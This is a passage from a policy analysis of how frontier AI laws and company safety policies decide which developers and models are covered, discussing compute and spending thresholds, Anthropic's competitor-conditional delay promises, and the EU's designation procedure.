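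Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model partly on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can make a much larger difference to the count. Suppose the model in the example teaches a student that takes only 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The student is far below 10^26, but counting the teacher brings its total to more than 1.2 × 10^26. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but Casper and colleagues object that this figure left out the cost of training R1, its teacher. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum's counting guidelines, which would include only end-to-end training and leave out repeated work and discarded versions, because developers could then move much of a project into the activities that don't count.

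A separate cost threshold would make such manoeuvres harder. Generating data with a model takes a lot of compute but little money, while paying people to write it is expensive but takes no compute, so a developer can lower one total by raising the other. The final version of SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, so a developer could avoid it by staying below either number. Under the principle that Casper and colleagues propose, a developer would have to stay below both.

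### Whether outsiders can check the count

Published accounts of SB 53 disagree about whether any model had crossed its threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model had, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI counts Grok-3 as having crossed it in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) states that outside analysts put a few models over the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

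The Brookings account is probably wrong. Every model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was within a factor of ten of the threshold, or already past it. Brookings also estimates that five to eight companies currently fall under the law, which would require each of them to have at least started training a model above the threshold.

None of these writers had the developers' own records, so their disagreement shows how little the public can verify but doesn't refute the claim that an auditor can verify compute. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer that believes it is below the threshold doesn't have to file anything. New York's law requires a disclosure statement with names, addresses, owners and contacts, and lets the regulator ask for more. An itemised compute report would close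 much of this gap, but only if developers that say they are just below the threshold also have to file one.

### Capability thresholds and judgement

The capability thresholds in company safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's threshold for serious help with biological weapons, are also absolute. Whether a model reaches one doesn't depend on what other developers' models can do or on how much compute was used. A developer that reaches the same dangerous ability with a tenth of another's compute crosses the same threshold. Capability thresholds therefore fit the purpose of most safety rules better than compute thresholds do.

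It is hard to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Someone has to decide how much help is "serious", which tasks to test, and how hard to push the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes several problems with such tests. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the results, and a model may score well because it saw the test questions during training. Testing for help with biological weapons requires rare expertise and sensitive information. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform the task, but if it fails, they may not have found the right method. There is also no standard procedure, so two careful teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. A numerical threshold still requires judgement, as METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's doubling threshold showed.

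Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if lawmakers use dangerous capabilities to decide which developers have any duties, developers will have a reason not to look for those capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. A compute threshold doesn't create this incentive, since a developer can't avoid knowing roughly how much compute it has bought. They consider the incentive especially harmful because the public currently relies on large developers to investigate these risks.

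SB 53 partly avoids this problem by using the two kinds of threshold for different purposes. Companies that exceed its compute and revenue thresholds must write a safety framework and describe the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. A covered developer can't escape the law by declining to test, but it can still choose weak tests or set its capability thresholds high, because the law prescribes neither.

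### Covering developers by size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on researching and developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that lawmakers could also count spending on compute alone. They estimate that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems in 2025.

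Rules about individual models can easily miss dangers that don't come from the features of any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, which a foreign government then steals and uses to train its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each far below a compute threshold, and get results that none of them could produce alone.

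Regulating companies rather than models also avoids some problems of definition. SB 53 requires a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so someone has to decide when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and before any decision likely to increase its systems' abilities substantially, whether or not it calls the result a new model. They also expect spending thresholds to need fewer updates, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their products.

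Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a spending threshold with American financial regulation, which often sets requirements by an institution's size because financial products change quickly. Companies could try to divide their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat firms under common control as one. California similarly adds affiliates' revenue together. Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be easy to spot, since few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier. That argument is weaker for a company that relabels its spending instead of dividing it, because their sample definition depends partly on the "express or foreseeable aim" of the research, which leaves room for argument about what to count.

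Whether a threshold measures revenue or spending matters a great deal for a laboratory funded mainly by investors. Suppose a laboratory has $10 million in revenue, spends $2 billion a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. California would require it to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but not to write a safety framework. The federal draft's $50 million revenue minimum would exempt it from all frontier duties, while a $1 billion spending threshold would cover it.

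This is a serious weakness in the revenue thresholds. Under SB 53, the state must recommend updates that keep the large-developer category aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers", and the laboratory in this example plainly has resources. Revenue measures success with customers, which can come long after a company has built a dangerous model. The $50 million minimum is harder to defend than the $500 million tier, because developers below it are exempt from even the basic duties.

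Spending thresholds can still miss an efficient laboratory. A company that reaches the leaders' level on $300 million a year would fall outside the $1 billion rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach could become inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because the most advanced systems would continue to bring new risks.

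### When compute and capability come apart

A compute threshold is useful only while compute remains a good guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms weaken that link every year, and techniques applied after pretraining weaken it further. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 1.25 × 10^26, even though its training compute is far below the American threshold.

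OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, raised a different problem. The company trained it to reason at length before answering, and it generally performs better when it has more time to do so. Developers and users can therefore increase its ability by using more compute each time they run it, and a training threshold doesn't count this extra compute. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047.

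In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that a shift away from pretraining could undermine most of the frontier AI laws in force or in draft in early 2025. He cited reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs and might be running short of good data. If progress moved to other methods, he expected more companies to produce frontier models and regulators to lose track of them. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had stopped yielding large gains, and the size of Grok-3 suggests that at least one leading developer was still scaling up sharply. But his argument doesn't depend on a complete halt, because a compute threshold becomes less reliable whenever other methods add a lot of ability for little training compute.

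The best defence of fixed thresholds is that regulators need a cheap way to decide which models to examine. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 Transformer article, proposes that regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above a compute threshold, and restrict a model only if the tests find a problem. Without the threshold, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests, including startups whose models are very unlikely to be dangerous. Regulators could use other possible filters, such as the number of users, only after release. The article also argues that new abilities are likely to appear first in the models with the most compute, even if smaller models acquire them later.

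This defence is convincing for the first appearance of a danger, but much less so for its spread. Once a large model has shown that an ability is possible, distillation and better algorithms can bring it to models that the filter never selects. Counting the teacher model's compute toward the student's total would help when the same company trains both. This is harder when a developer distils another company's model through paid access, because the developer doesn't know how much compute the other company used. Casper and colleagues would allow estimates in that case, and the separate cost threshold would be a second check.

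Reasoning at run time is harder to include in a compute threshold. Transformer suggests that regulators could also consider the compute used to run a model. But the total for a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, so a rule that added up all use would mainly measure popularity. A rule could instead be based on the compute used for a single answer, but developers rarely publish that figure, and researchers know less about how it relates to ability than they do for training compute. Capability tests that give the model plenty of time to think are a better way to account for run-time reasoning.

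Developers can also avoid regulation by staying just below a threshold. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on how to define frontier AI, compare this with American bank customers who split large transactions to keep each one under the $10,000 reporting limit. Developers are more likely to use creative accounting near the threshold than to hide an entire frontier training run, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars and would be known to many people.

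The harm from missing a model depends on what the law provides below the threshold. The European Commission can decide that a model below 10^25 operations has equivalent capabilities and bring it under the stricter rules. California has no equivalent power, so a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 has no frontier duties even if later tests show that one of them is dangerous. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite DeepSeek's models as an example that the California law would not capture. US government tests found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and to users bypassing their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

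The gap also affects smaller models from companies that the law already covers. OpenAI's largest models can make it a frontier developer, but California requires release reports only for frontier models, so OpenAI could release a small distilled model without a report. The law encourages developers to report serious incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

If compute is only a first filter, there is a good case for a lower threshold with light initial duties. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations would allow for a fivefold gain from later techniques. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest it would cover many more models, but California's basic report is short, and developers can include it in documents they already publish. California's lawmakers instead narrowed SB 53 by removing models below its compute threshold.

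## The case for safety commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic wrote its competitor-conditional commitments for a situation in which a company has voluntarily accepted strict duties and finds that its rivals haven't. Coverage rules such as SB 53 decide which developers have duties, but they don't help a company in this position. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that a company that stops alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research.

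Anthropic's chief executive also worries about who would take over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In his November essay, he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed that nobody could build AI safely.

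Stopping is a mistake for a careful developer only if its presence reduces the risk from its competitors by more than its own models add. As a hypothetical example, suppose the careful developer adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and three careless ones add 1 point each, for a total of about 3.2%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3.0%. If its absence raises the risk from each competitor by 0.1 points, the total rises to 3.3%. The break-even point is an increase of about 0.07 points per competitor.

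Amodei offers some evidence that Anthropic's safety practices influence its competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, and competition from a careful company can also push others to hurry. He also writes that this influence still works to some extent when Anthropic isn't leading, which weakens the case for keeping up under all circumstances.

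The argument for going ahead fails if no rival could catch up during a pause, or if all the rivals are careful too. Anthropic's conditional promises to delay cover roughly these two cases.

### What Appendix A promises

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists three scenarios.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|---|
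| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | "Strong evidence" about all of them | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
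| General upleveling | A competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about the safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross the threshold is the doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic announced in November 2026. The other is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Neither of the promises to delay applies until Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

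In the lead scenario, the "strong argument" is a demanding standard. Anthropic would have to show that using or stealing the model would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including teams backed by a powerful state and malicious insiders up to the chief executive. It would also have to show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

The lead scenario is easier to leave than to enter. Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead before the promise applies, but the promise ends as soon as the company stops believing that the lead is significant. A rumour about a rival's internal model might be enough to change that belief, even though it wouldn't be clear evidence.

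The scenario with careful competitors is hard to enter for a different reason, which is that the evidence has to cover every relevant competitor. A single careless one releases Anthropic from the promise entirely, even if the others are excellent. If there are four competitors and Anthropic is 90% sure of each one's safeguards, it can be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), assuming the judgements are independent.

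Neither promise to delay applies if at least one competitor is level with Anthropic and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards, which is probably the usual situation in a close race between several companies. The upleveling promise still applies in that situation, and at any level of capability. If a rival develops a better filter for questions about biological weapons and Anthropic could build one just as cheaply, Anthropic has to make a significant effort to do so. This trigger is the easiest to check, since a company can often see what its rivals' products refuse to do, but the promise is also the weakest.

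### Who decides whether a scenario applies

Anthropic judges all three triggers itself. Under the policy, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret and apply it. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment follows from it.

Outsiders have some influence. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must get an external review of any report that covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees an almost complete version and publishes its disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must approve the reviewer.

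Anthropic has to compare itself with its rivals in a report only if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. A company that judged its own models safe enough would not have to explain publicly why it thought it had no clear lead.

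Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Cautious managers could therefore delay without clear evidence, but the policy doesn't require them to.

### From a strict default to a lenient one

When Anthropic first promised to pause, in September 2023, it measured risk against a world without other advanced AI systems. It explained in a footnote that letting a company excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to someone else's would result in a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments.

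The October 2024 rewrite made the exception easier to use. An ordinary careless competitor could now trigger it, whereas the 2023 text had described something close to a rogue state. The exception applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements in that case, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Anthropic kept the exception in version 2.2, from May 2025.

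Under both versions, though, strict safeguards were the default, and a rival's behaviour could only be a reason to relax them. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was safely below it. If the company then couldn't put the required safeguards or adequate interim ones in place, it had to withdraw the model from use or even delete it, and pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

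Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Anthropic keeps its lenient safeguards when it knows too little about its competitors, whereas it previously kept its strict ones. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declined to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. A competitor's behaviour is now mainly a reason for Anthropic to become stricter.

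Later amendments changed this slightly. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may consider pausing even if Appendix A doesn't require it. Version 3.4 narrowed the research threshold, so that it isn't met when AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Because the threshold defines "highly capable", that change also narrowed the two promises to delay.

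The old default was less secure than its wording suggests. Anthropic's policy was already voluntary in 2023, and the company's board could rewrite it, as it eventually did. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and a plan for outside review, so people outside Anthropic can now learn more about its reasoning, but they no longer have a clear prior promise to judge that reasoning against.

### Two leaders and the burden of proof

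The wording of the lead scenario puts the burden of proof on the case for delay. The following example uses invented probabilities to show how much this matters. It takes "clear evidence" to mean 90% confidence, although Anthropic gives no figure.

Companies A and B are each about to finish a highly capable model, and both have adopted Anthropic's promise. Each estimates the chance that no rival will soon have a comparable model. The table compares the existing promise with a reverse default, under which a company must delay unless it has clear evidence that a rival will soon catch up.

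| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no rival will soon have such a model | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that a rival will | 40% | 70% |
| Delay only with clear evidence of a lead | No delay | No delay |
| Delay unless there is clear evidence of a close rival | Delay | Delay |

Neither company changed its beliefs between the last two rows. For any estimate between 10% and 90%, the default decides the outcome.

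If A is nine months ahead, it has time to make its model safer without losing the lead. The promise is meant for this situation, but A doesn't know it is that far ahead, so it carries on. If A and B are level and both have excellent safeguards, but each is only 80% sure that the other's are good, neither has the strong evidence that would bind it to the promise to match careful competitors. Both go ahead, even though each would have been willing to wait for the other.

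The reverse default is risky too, because a third company, C, may be careless and closer than A and B realise. If A and B both delay, C takes the lead, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. A two-month delay that lapses unless the company renews it would give C less time to get ahead than an open-ended one.

How much confidence a company should need depends on which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the chance that it has a clear lead, *L* the loss from skipping a useful delay, and *H* the harm from a delay that hands ground to a careless rival. Delaying is the better choice if

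*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

A 90% requirement makes sense if *H* is nine times as large as *L*. The reverse default, delaying whenever *p* is above 10%, makes sense if *L* is nine times as large as *H*. If *H* and *L* are equal, the threshold is 50%, and A should delay while B continues.

Anthropic's collective-action argument gives a reason to think *H* is large, but not that it is many times larger than *L*. At this level of capability, *L* includes the chance that the leader's own model causes a catastrophe. *H* is also small if the rival that catches up is about as careful as the leader. Requiring clear evidence therefore favours going ahead more than that argument justifies.

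The word "soon" also matters, and Anthropic doesn't define it. Amodei writes in his November essay that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (passage reposted on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If "soon" means within six months, the lead scenario will almost never apply. That scenario would become more likely if a company used AI to speed up its research and pulled away from the others.

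### Whether Anthropic is in the lead scenario now

Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold makes this a practical question. The lead scenario's first condition is that Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one. It may not have one yet, because it based its announcement on expected models rather than its newest one. An expected model would also meet the condition if it were imminent, but as Zinner points out, the securities filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind or when it expects them.

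The second condition requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Amodei's remark about leads of a few months suggests that Anthropic has no such evidence. There is also no public sign that it has strong evidence of good safeguards at every relevant competitor. Based on what is publicly known, probably neither promise to delay applies, and only the upleveling promise does.

Anthropic itself has not given this answer in its main announcements. In the filing, it wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement by November 12. Readers can't tell whether the company had considered and rejected the lead scenario or hadn't yet decided.

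On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed anyway, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. He said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and he didn't attribute the delay to having a lead. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

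These steps count against the common criticism that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and would wait for the whole industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's first securities filing in October that way. A month later, Anthropic slowed down on its own, at least for a while. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that the delay was only one of several costly steps, and that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

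But Mowshowitz's reading fits the written promises better than Anthropic's later behaviour does. Anthropic chose to delay, and Appendix A does not oblige it to do so again.

### Marginal risk and the clauses of other developers

Other large developers have also made their safety commitments depend on what rivals do, in quite different ways. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

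This resembles Anthropic's 2025 policy more than its current one. OpenAI has to prove that loosening its safeguards is justified, so it keeps them when it is unsure about a rival. In the example above, A and B would both keep theirs. The clause has a weakness, because staying just ahead of a very careless rival is a low standard, and only the condition about overall risk prevents a large reduction in safeguards.

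Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It recommended some protections for the whole industry, and the company wrote that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The framework set no standard of evidence for deciding that others had not. Meta's framework of the same month built the comparison into its capability threshold. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. Under that wording, a dangerous ability may not count if people can already get it elsewhere, and Meta would never have to announce that it was lowering a safeguard.

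The dates matter, since companies revise these documents often. Anthropic alone published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

All of these clauses raise the question of what a company should compare its model with. If companies compare their models with whatever rivals have released, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts a model up to 10% riskier than the other's latest. If the first model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the tenth release after it can carry about 2.6% (1% × 1.1¹⁰). Each release would be within the 10% limit, though neither company had decided that a 2.6% chance was acceptable.

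A fixed comparison avoids this. In version 2.2, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with its model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Version 3.4 keeps part of this approach, since its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others have already done.

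Anthropic therefore uses a fixed comparison to describe the danger and, in some cases, a moving one to decide whether to go ahead. This is more honest than using the moving comparison for both, because readers can see how high the risk has become, but it doesn't stop the risk from rising.

### Whether conditional promises are still worth making

Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that safety policies can do much of their good even if they are not "ironclad". If governments become serious about AI risk, they can make companies' existing voluntary practices the minimum that regulation requires. If they don't, voluntary practices may be the best protection available. Policies also help people agree on which risks matter and what could reduce them.

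Karnofsky is right that these benefits come largely from visible practice. A regulator can copy a testing method or a security measure whether or not its inventor promised to keep using it. But until a company has to choose whether to delay, nobody can observe its willingness to do so. A promise to delay is therefore useful mainly for what it rules out in advance, and Appendix A rules out little. His argument supports publishing safety policies much better than it supports this default's leniency.

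Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction but disagrees with its substance. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

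Lifland also makes the pace depend on competitors, but he proposes the reverse default for a whole country, which would start from a pause and require evidence before ending it. A government is better placed to try this than a company because it can stop all its domestic developers at once, so none of them has to guess what the others are doing. It would still have to judge how close its foreign rivals are.

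Companies could also make their conditional promises easier to trigger by giving each other better evidence. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, encourages similar steps across the industry. An evaluator with access to both A and B could tell each that the other's safeguards were good without revealing how either company's models work. Under Anthropic's current wording, though, a company that doesn't want to delay has little reason to ask for that evidence.

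## The case for designation by an outside body

A regulator with legal powers can demand information from all developers and then decide which ones have frontier status, without waiting for a developer to ask about its rivals' progress. A designation is a decision of this kind by a regulator or another outside body.

Designation by an outside body removes a conflict of interest. A developer that judges its own status also decides whether it has to publish reports, pay for audits or delay a product. It can benefit without lying, by settling every doubtful point in its own favour.

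An outside body can also see work that rivals hide from one another. Suppose companies A, B and C have internal models that score 80, 84 and 71 on the same test, while none of their released models scores above 70. Each company compares its internal model with its rivals' released ones and concludes that it leads. A regulator with all three internal scores would know that only B is right.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In its policy, it proposes that third parties determine which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their safety arguments are adequate. It asks these third parties to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and asks countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. In the meantime, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this through voluntary arrangements. Anthropic would benefit from rules that bind less careful rivals, but it would also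 give up a decision it now controls.

### How the EU decides

The EU AI Act has the most detailed procedure, which combines self-assessment with designation. It starts with a rebuttable presumption that a model is covered once its training compute crosses 10^25 operations, the threshold on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, unless the developer proves otherwise. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

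The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these articles to mean that developers should estimate their compute before the main pretraining run, so the two-week notification deadline can pass before the model exists. In the notification, developers give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how they reached it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone but should keep monitoring its total compute during and after training.

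A developer that disagrees with the classification can use its notification to argue that its model, despite the compute used to train it, is weaker than the most advanced models. It can cite actual or predicted benchmark results, but it can't argue that its safeguards have made the model safe. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

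The threshold is fixed, but a developer that contests its status faces a relative test, because the Commission doesn't treat "the most advanced" as a fixed level. A challenge over a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might fail one year and succeed the next. The developer still has to guess how its model ranks, but the Commission decides, and it also receives notifications from the developer's rivals.

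The Commission can designate a model whose developer should have notified it and didn't. It can also designate a model below the compute line if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for this, which include the model's test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users, as well as compute.

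| How the model gets its status | When the duties start | What the developer can do under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notifies the Commission that the model is above the line | When the model meets the condition | Send counterarguments with the notification |
| The Commission finds a model that the developer failed to notify | When the model met the condition, even if that was months earlier | Nothing specific, and it may face a fine |
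| The Commission finds equivalent capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the developer | Ask for reassessment after six months |

Reassessment is slower and narrower than an appeal. If the Commission designates a model on March 1, the developer can ask for reassessment from September 1. If the Commission refuses on December 1, the developer can ask again from June 1. Each request must give reasons that have arisen since the designation, so a developer that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start would have to go to court.

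Article 52 also doesn't provide this reassessment for models that got their status through the compute presumption. Such a model may fall far behind the leaders and still have no obvious way to lose that status. This is reasonable if the model remains dangerous, but it fits poorly with a definition that refers to the most advanced models.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model, a case California's law leaves unclear. A company generally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25. If the original is already in the systemic-risk category and the company neither knows nor can estimate its training compute, the limit falls to a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company planning a large modification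 therefore has a reason to find out how much compute was used to train the original.

### What the EU has done with these powers

No developer is publicly known to have contested its status, but this is only weak evidence that developers accept the system, because a dispute would begin in a confidential notification. The Commission also doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets, but a list of names would let outsiders notice a missing model and ask why.

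The compute line hasn't changed either, and is still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated to July 27, 2026. The Commission must amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states can block but don't have to pass as a new law. An internal note listed a review of the line among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

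An outside body that can update a definition may still leave it unchanged. The Commission has some reason to be careful, because developers plan large training runs around the current definition. But the longer the Commission waits to update it, the less the category distinguishes the most advanced models from the rest.

The Commission has been more willing to designate an AI product under a different law. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. That law covers the service's design and use but not how OpenAI builds and trains its models, so the decision doesn't settle any model's status under the AI Act.

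### Who chooses in the United States

The United States has no comparable procedure. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). It isn't publicly clear who decides which models belong in the framework, or by what criteria. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details. The companies involved may know more than the public, but a developer outside the framework has no published test to apply to itself.

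The White House accord of September 2026 covers the companies that signed it. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), names six companies that have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It is unclear how the White House chose these six. The list includes Nvidia, best known for its chips, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop their own models. A signed list shows who made the promises, but it is a poor way to find frontier developers because a company can stay off it by refusing to sign.

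California's yearly review lets the Department of Technology recommend new definitions but not designate individual developers. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations in February 2027, just after the first review. The department could recommend a lower threshold in January 2028, and the legislature could pass it that autumn. The change would normally take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the release. The European Commission could designate the same model as soon as it had enough evidence.

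The Center for Data Innovation would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI testing, update a federal definition. The agency would consult companies and base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks. This could be faster than California's process, but developers would still assess for themselves whether they met the definition unless the agency also named them.

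*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, counts the choice of which companies to cover among California's important early decisions. It supports an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The same approach could work for frontier status, with a state agency checking the compute and revenue figures that companies report.

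The heads of three leading developers published plans in 2026 that go further than any of these arrangements. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the proposals of Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Sam Altman at OpenAI and Amodei at Anthropic. All three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. They would apply this only to a small class of the most powerful models. They disagree mainly over how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft.

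Their agreement on outside testing doesn't settle who would choose the models to test. A standards body could name the models itself, or it could define the class and let developers decide whether their models belong to it. The choice matters a great deal if the agency can block releases, because a developer that wrongly left its model out could release it before the agency saw it. Amodei's plan therefore needs either designation or a low threshold above which every developer must report.

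### Whether the outside body has the skill

Critics of designation doubt that governments have enough technical staff. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained stronger powers, including to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that would use these powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). By late September, the AI Office's safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times article summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter. That is roughly one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which doesn't include newer models.

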